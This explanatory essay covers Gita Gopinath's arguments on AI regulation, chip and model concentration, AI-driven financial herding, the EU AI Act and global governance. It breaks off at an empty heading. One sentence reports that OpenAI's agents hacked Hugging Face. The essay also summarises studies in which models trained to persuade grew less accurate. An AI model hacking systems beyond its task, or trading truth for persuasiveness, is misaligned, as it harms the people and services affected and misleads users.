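# Gita Gopinath on AI regulation, market concentration and international cooperation

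## Who Gopinath is and where she has spoken about AI

Gita Gopinath is a macroeconomist at Harvard University. Until 2025 she was the second-ranking official of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's economies, advises governments and lends to them in crises. Her academic work is about exchange rates, international capital flows, debt and the dominance of the dollar. In 2023 and 2024 she argued that artificial intelligence (AI) needs new rules and that governments should coordinate them across borders. She approaches AI much as she would a pandemic or a trade war, as a shock that will affect countries and workers unevenly.

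Gopinath first came to Harvard in 2005 as a visiting professor, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Gita Gopinath returns to economics faculty after historic IMF leadership*. In January 2019 she went on leave to become the IMF's Chief Economist, the first woman in that post, and took charge of its research department and its main forecast, the *World Economic Outlook*. The IMF (2021) announced that she would return to Harvard in January 2022, after three years of leave, but she stayed in Washington as the IMF's First Deputy Managing Director, its second-highest post. She held that post until the end of August 2025, as the IMF (2025) had announced that July, and then returned to Harvard as the first Gregory and Ania Coffey Professor of Economics.

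As deputy, she oversaw the IMF's monitoring of the world economy and its analysis of budgets, monetary policy, debt and trade. She also worked on the large loan programmes for Argentina and Ukraine and represented the IMF at the G7 and G20. Earlier, during the pandemic, she had co-written a plan with targets for vaccinating the world at a feasible cost, which is probably the closest precedent in her record for what she later asked governments to do about AI. AI was a minor part of her work, and the Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, did not mention it when she listed Gopinath's achievements on her departure.

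### What the IMF can and cannot do

The IMF has 191 member countries. Its staff regularly review each member's economy and policies, a process the IMF calls surveillance. The IMF also publishes research, brings finance ministers and central bankers together, and lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, usually with conditions on their economic policy.

The IMF has no authority over technology companies, so it cannot license an AI model, fine a developer or block a merger. Its strongest means of influence is the conditions it attaches to loans, which affect only governments that need the money. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, do not need it. So when Gopinath called for AI regulation, she was asking others to act. A speech by a deputy managing director also does not commit the IMF's member countries, whose representatives on its Executive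 Board make the formal decisions.

### Adam Smith and the "artificial hand"

Gopinath set out her case on AI twice on Monday 5 June 2023, in an interview with the *Financial Times*, which the NZ Herald reprinted, and in a lecture at the University of Glasgow. In the interview, she called for governments to act quickly, saying that uncertainty about AI did not mean they had "the luxury of time to wait". *The IMF's No. 2 official says experts were wrong* (Prakash, 2023) quoted the passage the next day.

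Gopinath gave the lecture *The Power and Perils of the "Artificial Hand"* (2023) at the University of Glasgow, during a week celebrating the 300th anniversary of the birth of Adam Smith, the economist and moral philosopher who had studied and taught there. It was the first of the week's Hunter Lectures, and she also received an honorary doctorate (University of Glasgow, 2023). She asked what Smith, if he were alive, would make of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. She called it the "artificial hand", after Smith's "invisible hand", his image for the way people who pursue their own gain in a market can serve the public without meaning to. Smith too was writing before anybody could see what new machines would do, as he published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt unveiled his steam engine.

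Gopinath began with growth. Smith measured a nation's wealth by its people's living standards, and he thought higher productivity, or output per worker, would raise them. Global productivity growth had been slowing for more than a decade, and AI might reverse the trend. Smith would therefore "be wary of stifling the artificial hand of AI", she said in the edited text that Millennium Post published under her name as *Powers and perils of AI*.

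Gopinath then turned to what would have bothered Smith. He cared about the common worker, whom AI might displace. He also attacked the mercantile system of his day, under which the state granted trading monopolies to favoured companies. He wanted an economy that worked for everyone, "not simply a chosen few", a phrase from the lecture that Suh quoted for readers in Korea in *What would Adam Smith say today?* Gopinath pointed to the market for AI chips, where one company dominates. She said Smith might have concluded that "the invisible hand alone may not be enough" to spread the benefits.

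Gopinath ended her argument with Smith's first major book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, which traces moral behaviour to sympathy, our ability to imagine another person's joy or pain. She argued that software that talks like a person could weaken this bond between people and damage the information on which markets and societies depend. She thought there was "a good chance" that Smith would have supported rules to protect privacy and limit misinformation.

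None of this is evidence about AI, and she did not offer it as such, but it is a defensible reading of Smith. He was sceptical of governments that try to direct economic life, but he gave the state a role in education, justice and protection from exploitation, according to the University of Glasgow's *What would Adam Smith say about the problems we face today?* His views on banking are the best precedent, and are close to the mixture of competition and restriction that Gopinath wanted. Duncan and Nolan's *Adam Smith and the Bankers* shows that he wanted private banks to compete in issuing banknotes and also wanted restrictions on those banks, mainly to keep the monetary system stable. He admitted that such restrictions infringed natural liberty, and compared them to the law requiring builders to put up party walls to stop fire spreading between houses.

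But Smith's banking rules were few and specific, and he wrote them down soon after a Scottish bank had collapsed. Gopinath was asking for "an entirely new approach to public policy", largely to prevent harms that had not yet happened. Other admirers of Smith drew the opposite lesson from the same anniversary. At a forum in Seoul that June, Suh heard Min Kyung-kuk, the chairman of the Korea Hayek Society, complain that people forget how well markets regulate themselves and judge them on imperfect knowledge. Gopinath found it "telling" that more than 350 AI industry leaders had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI the week before her lecture. Smith warned that any new law merchants propose deserves long and suspicious examination, and he might well have asked what the signatories stood to gain from the rules that followed.

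### Her view of the benefits and the risks

Gopinath's position is much like the one she attributed to Smith. She thinks AI could make workers more productive and raise incomes across the world, but that nothing guarantees this, or that the winners will gain enough to compensate the losers. Governments therefore have to "carefully balance support for innovation with regulatory oversight". She ended the Glasgow lecture by saying that the debate was ongoing and that she did not claim to have all the answers.

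Her optimism about AI rested partly on early studies of people at work. In Glasgow she cited customer-service agents whose productivity rose by 14% with an AI assistant, and a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could add 7%, or about $7 trillion, to global output over a decade. *Harnessing AI for Global Good* (2023), her essay for the December issue of the IMF's magazine, *Finance & Development*, described an experiment that gave writing assignments to 453 college-educated professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, average time fell by 40% and quality rose by 18%. The essay also cited studies of firms suggesting that AI could raise annual growth in labour productivity by 2 to 3 percentage points on average.

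These effects are large, but they come from particular tasks and firms. A company that adopts a useful tool early may grow partly by taking business from its rivals, in which case the whole economy gains less than the company does. Gopinath conceded that it is difficult to derive an aggregate figure from such studies.

In the essay, she mainly called for a common international framework for AI, but she also discussed how unevenly the gains might fall. In the United States and Britain, at least 60% of employment is in occupations with high exposure to AI, according to an IMF working paper she drew on. In India the share is under 30%, and in Brazil and South Africa it is nearer 40%. Exposed workers include radiologists who read scans better with AI as well as workers whom AI replaces, so a country with low exposure has less to fear at first but also less to gain. It may still lose later if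 AI can do work such as that of an Indian call centre. Companies in rich countries could then bring that work home, and poorer countries would lose one of their ways of catching up.

### The Geneva speech

On 30 May 2024 Gopinath spoke at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations event in Geneva. She told the audience that most warnings about AI had concerned security, privacy, misinformation and ethics, and that she wanted to add an economic one. The IMF's *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024), the text of the speech, describes how AI could turn an ordinary downturn into a deep and long one.

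She worries that firms automate in good years, while they can still afford to keep their staff, then lay off large numbers in the next recession. AI will threaten a wider range of jobs then than earlier machines did. She also thinks tax systems should not favour automation over people, as she said they tend to in the United States, Germany and several other countries, but she ruled out a special tax on AI.

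The rest of the speech was about finance and supply chains. AI systems do badly when events differ from their training data, as they would in an unusual recession. Many trading systems might then sell risky assets at once and move into safe ones. Prices of the risky assets would fall, which would seem to confirm the decision to sell, and the systems would sell more. Something similar could happen in industry if companies let AI forecasts guide production. Models with outdated information would make one error after another, and output and inventories would swing more sharply.

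The three parts of Gopinath's argument do not have equal support. The part about jobs had historical evidence behind it, as research by Jaimovich and Siu had found that nearly 90% of automation-related job losses in the US since the mid-1980s came in the first year of recessions. She based the parts about the financial spiral and supply shortages on how AI systems would probably behave, with no past AI-driven crisis to test them against. She acknowledged this at the end, when she told her listeners that she was describing a significant risk and not making a prediction.

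### Since she left the IMF

While Gopinath was in office at the IMF, her own opinions were hard to distinguish from the institution's. *Millennium Post* printed the Glasgow text with her IMF title, followed directly by a note that the views were personal. But the IMF itself published the lecture, the essay and the Geneva speech, and she relied on its staff's research in the essay and the speech. Since September 2025 she has spoken as a professor, mostly about the economics of the AI boom.

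In January 2026 she recorded a podcast at Davos for the World Economic Forum (2026). She still expected AI to help growth, but gave a wide range of 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points added to annual productivity growth. Over ten years, the low figure would leave output per worker about 1% higher and the high one about 16% higher. The Goldman Sachs forecast she had used in Glasgow works out at roughly 0.7% a year, near the middle of that range. She warned that rapid change could bring growth without jobs, a smaller middle class and civil conflict.

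She was also newly concerned about the stock market. The previous autumn, she had published an estimate that a crash like the one that ended the dotcom boom would wipe out $35 trillion of wealth. She doubted that all the AI companies could earn enough to justify their valuations in what she called a "hyper competitive environment". That description is slightly at odds with her earlier warnings about concentration, although a single firm can dominate the supply of chips while the firms that buy them compete fiercely.

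In Geneva she had asked governments to reconsider tax incentives that favour automation, but she has since gone further. At a Harvard panel in March 2026, reported by DeSmith (2026) in *From the Studio*, she said that if AI moves a much larger share of income from workers to owners of capital, governments will not be able to pay for their present programmes without a higher tax on capital income. She did not expect them to raise that tax without "huge amounts of social turmoil". Her stronger position may reflect two more years of AI progress as much as her freedom from office.

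Her most recent long interview was Conversations with Tyler's *Gita Gopinath on Trade, Currencies, and Economic Transformation* (2026), recorded in August 2026. It covered whether AI will ease the burden of government debt or cause stagflation, meaning high inflation with little growth. She was setting up a Global Economics Lab at Harvard at the time.

Her detailed proposals for AI rules still date from her IMF years. At the Harvard panel, another economist, Dani Rodrik, raised the subject of regulation, complaining that society was leaving AI "entirely to big tech" and had not worked out how to regulate it. Gopinath, who spoke next, talked about inequality and tax.

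## The dangers she names: control by a few, and misinformation

Gopinath told an audience at the University of Glasgow that many advanced AI models need enormous computing power and huge amounts of data, and that a single company dominates the market for the chips best suited to AI. Because few companies can afford all this, she argued, the ability to build such models is concentrated in a handful of large corporations, despite the efforts of open-source developers, who release models for anyone to download and run.

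The same day, in the interview that the NZ Herald reprinted, she asked policymakers to watch for companies that gain an unassailable position, and warned against "supersized companies with huge amounts of data and computing power" that enjoy an "unfair advantage".

Most of this is fact, but the word "unfair" is disputable. High costs also keep nearly everyone from making airliners, and few people call that unfair. The advantage harms the public if the leaders can charge high prices for years, or if a firm that controls something its rivals need, such as chips, can use that control against them.

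Six months later Gopinath added, as evidence, that universities produced most machine-learning models until 2014, but in 2022 industry produced 32 significant ones and academia three. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, companies pulled ahead because they had better access to data, computing power and skilled people. *Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economist Anton Korinek and the technology scholar Jai Vipra (2024), reports that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

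The count of 32 to three shows that universities fell behind. It is much weaker evidence of concentration among companies, since 32 models could come from many competing firms. Gopinath's remedy addresses the universities' lag. She thought it would be a mistake not to fund AI research publicly, because such research "can highlight the costs of AI to societies", a subject that companies selling AI have less reason to study.

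Public money is unlikely to make universities leading AI developers again. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and spending on the most advanced systems had been roughly tripling each year. At that pace, the computing for a leading system in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion. Research on how AI affects jobs or public debate costs far less, if researchers can get access to the companies' models.

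### Why large firms have the advantage

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a model into three parts. The developer first pays for pre-training, the long computation in which the model learns from a vast amount of text. It then pays a smaller sum to adapt the model to each use. After that, each answer costs little to produce, so a firm that sells more can spread its initial costs over more customers.

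As a rough illustration based on their figures, suppose a model costs $130 million to train and then $1 to run for every 100,000 tokens, the word fragments AI firms use to measure text. (OpenAI charged about that much in late 2024, and the price was probably close to its running cost.) A firm that sells 100 million batches of 100,000 tokens has an average cost of $2.30 a batch, while a rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $14.

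The same model can also edit a letter, plan a holiday and check computer code, so a firm that has paid for it once can enter new markets cheaply. As training costs rise, a market of a given size has room for fewer firms. But the AI market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than training costs.

Big technology companies have a further advantage in data, because they hold their users' searches, emails and videos. Newcomers could once collect much of what they needed from the open web, but 79% of US news sites in one survey had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. Privacy laws that stop companies from passing on personal data protect users, but they can also protect the firms that already have the most data. Privacy and company size, which Gopinath raised as concerns in the same interview, can therefore pull policy in opposite directions.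 A partial answer is to restrict how a company moves data between its own businesses, as the EU already does for some large platforms.

A company may also own several stages of production, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs AI chips, trains models on them and puts the models into Gmail. Customers can benefit because one owner adds a single profit margin, while separate firms would each add their own. But integration can also give a company power over its competitors. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider, and was also developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra thought it could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI.

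Despite these pressures, the market for models became more competitive while they were studying it. The first version of their paper, from September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. That was three months after Gopinath's lecture, so her worry fitted the market at the time. By November 2024, 16 AI labs had models that outscored the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers, and the top model would beat the second in only about 55% of comparisons. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

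The chip market was more concentrated. In a February 2024 report, Wells Fargo estimated Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at 98%. Revenue was also less evenly spread than model ability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose AI products ran on OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI.

Gopinath was right about chips, but she underestimated how many companies would find the money to compete. There are still few competitors by the standards of most industries. According to *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, published by SUERF, a European association for research on money and finance, only a handful of firms produce the several hundred models on the market, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta dominate.

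### From "supersized" to "hypercompetitive"

By 2026 Gopinath was describing the AI industry differently. She doubted AI companies' valuations in her January podcast for the World Economic Forum, and in November she went further on an Indian podcast, according to IANS's *Gita Gopinath warns of correction in AI boom* (2026). Companies were investing close to $1 trillion in AI in 2026 alone, and in such a "hypercompetitive landscape" she found it hard to see how each of them could earn the money back. She expected share prices to fall, though nobody could predict when, and thought the shock could reduce US growth to zero or below.

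The two descriptions are compatible. AI labs cut prices to compete for customers, which leaves them with thin profits. They also compete for chips by placing enormous orders, which enrich Nvidia. Nvidia would have much less power over the labs if they were less anxious to outdo one another.

Some tension remains. "Supersized companies" with huge amounts of data sound more like Google or Microsoft than a chipmaker, and if such companies are struggling to recover their investment, none of them has an unassailable position yet. But Gopinath had only asked governments to be vigilant in case one emerged, not predicted that it would.

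The AI market could still become concentrated. Korinek and Vipra recall that many early online platforms also competed at a loss, until most had to leave the market and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. The correction Gopinath now expects could therefore bring about the concentration she feared in 2023. Unlike a social network, though, ChatGPT becomes little more useful to each user when other people join. On the other hand, a leading lab can use its best model to help build the next one, and might pull further ahead each time. The outcome will depend largely on whether the firms that survive a crash can raise their prices or free open-source models hold them down.

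Her own example is complicated because the chip supplier and its customers depend on each other. Nvidia invests in AI labs, and the labs use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. The chips are real and do real work, but some of Nvidia's sales depend on its own investments. If a lab fails, Nvidia loses both a customer and its stake in the lab. Such deals can also affect competition between the labs. When OpenAI raised money in October 2024, it insisted that its investors, including Nvidia, stay out of rival labs.

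Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, described the same pattern among hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. They invest in AI labs, which then buy computing capacity from them. They also borrow heavily, and their share of new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of corporate debt, rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. She wrote that in a severe case, a fall in the market could cascade through these indebted and interlinked firms.

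Georgieva, like Gopinath in 2026, was worried about a crash. In 2023 Gopinath had mainly been worried about market power, which needs a different remedy. Regulators can limit bank lending to AI companies, as Georgieva suggested. That would contain the losses from a crash, but it would not make chips cheaper or let a new lab into the market. The concerns overlap in one place, since Gopinath also feared that financial firms relying on the same few models would all make the same mistakes.

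A crash would hurt many countries that have no AI industry. In *The Third Wave*, a speech to an Atlanta Fed conference in May, Gopinath (2026) put foreign holdings of US shares at about $41 trillion. That is 44% of the yearly output of the world outside the United States, up from about 20% before the 2008 financial crisis.

### Countries with compute and countries without

Many of the same countries may get a small share of the gains. Gopinath has mostly treated this as a question of access. In her 2023 essay she feared that poorer countries would lose their advantage in services such as call centres, and she wanted processors and data to flow to them freely. When she spoke of a powerful few in Glasgow, she meant corporations. She came closer to saying that a few countries hold the capability in her Atlanta speech, where she said that some have a big advantage in sectors such as chips. But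 she was talking about trade, and explaining why such advantages lead to protectionism.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) states outright that the leading AI companies are in just a few economies, and that few economies can build the most advanced chips, data centres and models. Georgieva warned in October that the AI boom could leave some nations behind, as reported in The Jakarta Post's *AI 'widening economic inequality', IMF boss warns* (2026).

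Even China, the main rival to the United States, has far less compute, meaning the chips and data centres that AI needs. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, examined a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much power the computers inside could draw, and used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, the Huawei site would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

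Huawei's total sales also suggest a gap, which matters because a comparison of two sites could mislead if China had spread its chips over many smaller ones. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and each has roughly three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. On these estimates, all of them together have less computing power than Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. These figures exclude any foreign chips in Chinese data centres.

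The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in chips. Several Chinese labs already ranked very close to the American leaders in late 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra. A country can evidently build competitive models with less compute, at least if it has China's engineers and money.

Economies of scale explain why few firms build advanced models, but only partly explain why those firms are in so few countries. Governments have also contributed to this concentration. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018, and China has placed controls on rare earths and the technology to process them. The World Bank calls key layers of the industry "choke points" because whoever controls one can limit other countries' access to AI. Competition authorities, which can block mergers, cannot overrule another government's export controls.

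Most countries cannot realistically build a rival to the leading models, and the World Bank argues that they do not need one. It recommends cheap tools that work over text messages and basic phones, adapted to local languages, and systems that can work with several suppliers. A country can then benefit from AI without making it, much as most countries use aircraft without building them. This depends on the suppliers continuing to compete and on their governments continuing to let them sell abroad.

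### Machines that talk like people

The other main danger Gopinath names is misinformation. In her lecture at the University of Glasgow, she said that generative AI can turn a vast store of knowledge into convincing messages that people may not be able to tell from a human's. It also "hallucinates", meaning it states falsehoods and defends them with confidence. She borrowed the phrase "fake intimacy" from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that AI could form close relationships with people and use those relationships to change their beliefs. He thinks this could destabilise whole societies, because religions and nations rest on stories that many people accept.

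She worries about two kinds of signal that markets and societies depend on: prices, which show what is scarce and what people want, and the emotional cues people rely on when they deal with one another.

Since then, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) have tested how well AI persuades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, they report three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Participants discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. They also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training in persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The most persuasive models filled their answers with facts and evidence, or what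 looked like them, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) studied real elections by randomly assigning voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by around 10 points.

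These results support Gopinath on the main point. Fluent machines can change people's minds, and they become less truthful when developers push them to persuade. The experiments give less support to "fake intimacy", since the models succeeded in short conversations with strangers, mostly by offering information. Neither experiment tested months of conversation with an AI companion, which might work differently. The effects would probably be smaller outside a study, because the researchers recruited people to talk, whereas a political campaign would first have to get their attention. Neither team studied prices or markets, so her claim about economic information remains a conjecture.

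The same ability can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

AI's effect on public debate therefore depends heavily on who trains a model and for what purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training could make a small open-source model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. Open-source models reduce a few companies' control over AI, but they also let people build persuasive systems without those companies' safeguards, so reducing one of the dangers Gopinath names can worsen the other.

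## The rules she asked for, at home and across borders

Lawmakers wrote most existing rules for machines that could not hold a conversation. In the lecture, as Millennium Post printed it, Gopinath said that AI "might be an entirely new game". She argues that generative AI is different because it mimics human thought and speech, so people may come to rely on its judgement even when it repeats the biases in its data. It is also spreading much faster than electricity or the combustion engine did, and a model trained in one country can serve users everywhere.

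Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, disagrees. He argues in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* that AI does not need an entirely new policy vocabulary. He would write fewer rules for categories of AI system and pay more attention to incentives, safeguards and accountability. His argument is persuasive for many everyday harms. A bank that refuses people loans because they belong to a minority breaks the same law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. But courts mostly act after the harm is done, and they have to establish who caused it, which is hard when even the developer cannot explain what a model did.

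Many economists now share Gopinath's wish for new institutions. In July 2026 more than 200 people, over half of them economists, signed a letter asking policymakers to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026).

### The EU's AI Act

The only law Gopinath praised was the EU's AI Act, then a draft. It takes a risk-based approach, placing stricter duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. She said at the University of Glasgow that the act would ban the worst systems, such as those governments use to rank people by social compliance ("social scoring"). It would allow the next-riskiest systems but require transparency and human oversight.

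The Act came into force in August 2024 with this structure intact, but the EU has since postponed much of it.

| Part of the Act | Examples | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, manipulation, emotion recognition at work | Since February 2025 |
| Ban added in 2026 | Systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses that stand alone | Sorting job applications, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
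| High-risk uses built into products | Robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT | Since August 2025, with EU enforcement since August 2026 |

The examples come from the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, and most of the dates from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The delay happened partly because member states were late in appointing authorities and the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready, as Niestadt (2026) explained to the European Parliament in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Parliament passed the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

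The ban on social scoring is in force, but the first duties of transparency and human oversight for high-risk uses will not apply until four and a half years after Gopinath's lecture.

The original draft also had a gap because it classified uses, and a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model can write a poem or help a hacker. Negotiators therefore added separate duties for the developers of such models, which are now the strictest part of the law in practice. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

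The Commission has begun to use these powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about safety incidents. OpenAI's agents had earlier hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still depend on what the companies declare about themselves.

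### Privacy, misinformation and human control

Gopinath's other requests were much less detailed. She warned that firms could unknowingly make confidential data public and that biased models could decide who gets a loan. These two concerns can conflict, because a lender needs to know its customers' ethnicity to check whether its model treats ethnic groups equally, and this is the kind of data that privacy law protects most strictly. The EU's 2026 amendments let companies process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but do not require them to look for it.

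Gopinath did not say who should decide what counts as misinformation, and a government that can order false statements taken down can also suppress true ones. The EU has avoided part of this problem by requiring developers to mark AI-generated content. The mark shows readers that a machine produced the content, but not whether the content is true, and people who run an open-source model for propaganda can leave it off.

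She was most alarmed about losing control of AI. The risks could be "severe and even existential" if humans hand over critical systems in areas such as medicine and infrastructure, she said in remarks quoted in Central Banking's *AI may demand 'entirely new' regulatory approach*. The AI Act classifies surgical robots and the safety systems of critical infrastructure as high-risk, so both will eventually need human oversight. The EU may apply less of the Act in medicine where the rules for medical devices already contain similar requirements, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

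Even then, a doctor who approves hundreds of a model's recommendations a day may stop checking them. Joanna Bryson, who writes on AI governance, argues that oversight is therefore too narrow a goal. She wants AI systems to express the intentions of the people who operate them, so those people can answer for the results. Gopinath did not say whether a hospital, a developer or a regulator should have to prove that a human was really in charge.

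### Rules for finance

Gopinath's proposals for finance are her most specific. It is also clearest who would enforce them, because national supervisors can already inspect and punish banks.

The spiral of selling Gopinath described in Geneva is more likely if many firms use similar models trained on similar data. In her 2023 essay, she wrote that dependence on a few models could put "herd mentality on steroids".

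A rough example with invented numbers shows why similarity between the models matters. Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 4%, and every 1% fall leads the models to sell enough to lower prices by another 0.5%. The first round of selling takes off 2%, the next 1%, and so on, until prices have fallen 8%. In general, the total fall is the first fall divided by 1 − *f*, where *f* is the further percentage fall that each 1% fall causes. If *f* is 0.8, prices fall 20%, and if it is 1 or more, the selling never dies down by itself. But if half the money in the *f* = 0.8 case followed different models that didn't sell, *f* would drop to 0.4 and the total fall would be less than 7%.

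On 19 October 1987 US share prices fell by more than a fifth, partly because many funds followed "portfolio insurance" programs, much simpler than today's AI, that sold as prices fell. Systems that learn for themselves could be more dangerous because nobody can read their selling rules in advance, though they could also be safer if some of them learn to buy when others rush to sell. Gopinath is pessimistic because "no two recessions tend to be the same" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *IMF official delivers stark warning on AI’s potential*).

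In the speech published by the IMF, she suggested that banks and companies that issue securities should disclose how they use AI, where their models come from and what circuit breakers they have, meaning limits that stop automated selling. A supervisor could then see how many banks depend on one developer. That count would understate the danger, though, because models from different developers can share training data and react alike. Circuit breakers give people time to think, but investors who expect a pause may hurry to sell before it.

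She also wanted firms to test their models against "events like no other". A supervisor would have to run such a test on many firms at once, because a bank whose model sells early in a crisis looks prudent when tested alone, and the damage appears only when all the others sell too. Gopinath recognised that supervisors would need training to do this, and she thought AI tools could help them spot trouble sooner.

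In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB (2026)), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed 12 "sound practices" for firms that use AI. They cover model choice, transparency and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). These practices overlap with much of her list. But the FSB only "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to them, and most concern how one firm manages its own AI, whereas herding arises between firms.

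Regulators in the US and Canada and at the FSB warned about AI that summer, emphasising high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks, as Randall (2026) reported in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. Canada's banking regulator has since considered minimum standards, which it could enforce, according to Chouiekh (2026) in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*.

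### The case for global rules

Banks already have international standards, and Gopinath wanted something similar for AI. In late 2023 the EU, the United States, Britain and China were taking different approaches. She thought separate regimes would slow the spread of AI's benefits, presumably because companies facing many sets of rules may skip smaller markets. She also thought they could encourage "dangerous rivalries" and deepen fragmentation, the splitting of the world economy into blocs. In Glasgow she had called for global rules. By December she was asking for global principles to help countries bring their own laws closer together, an easier goal.

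She took two models from climate policy, the Paris Agreement and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Under the 2015 agreement, each country sets its own emissions target, reports on its progress and is supposed to set a more ambitious target every five years, but faces no penalty if it misses one. The IPCC has scientists assess published research but does no research of its own. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later.

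The climate comparison has weaknesses. Governments can measure emissions in tonnes, but they have no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is. An IPCC assessment also takes five to seven years, which is far too long for AI. On the other hand, only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an AI agreement would have fewer important parties than a climate agreement. The larger problem is that the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC the same month.

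### What governments have done since 2023

Gopinath named several signs of progress in her essay. One was the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Another was President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025.

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The first summit had "Safety" in its title, which the hosts replaced with "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi.

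Of her proposals, the one for an expert body has come closest to being realised. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and which appears far more often than the IPCC's assessments. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both can inform governments but not bind them.

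In September 2026, twenty countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification", according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

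Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has continued to push for a "technology stability" board, a name similar to that of the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. He raised AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, in November, but the Canadian account of the meeting included no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 3 December his AI minister was still telling reporters that the board was urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The EU also renewed its push for a global agreement after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

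Washington accepts some coordination. The FSB planned to finish its sound practices for AI adoption as a product of the US presidency of the G20, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*. Regulators who already know one another seem able to agree on narrow technical standards even when a global framework is not possible.

### Objections to global rules

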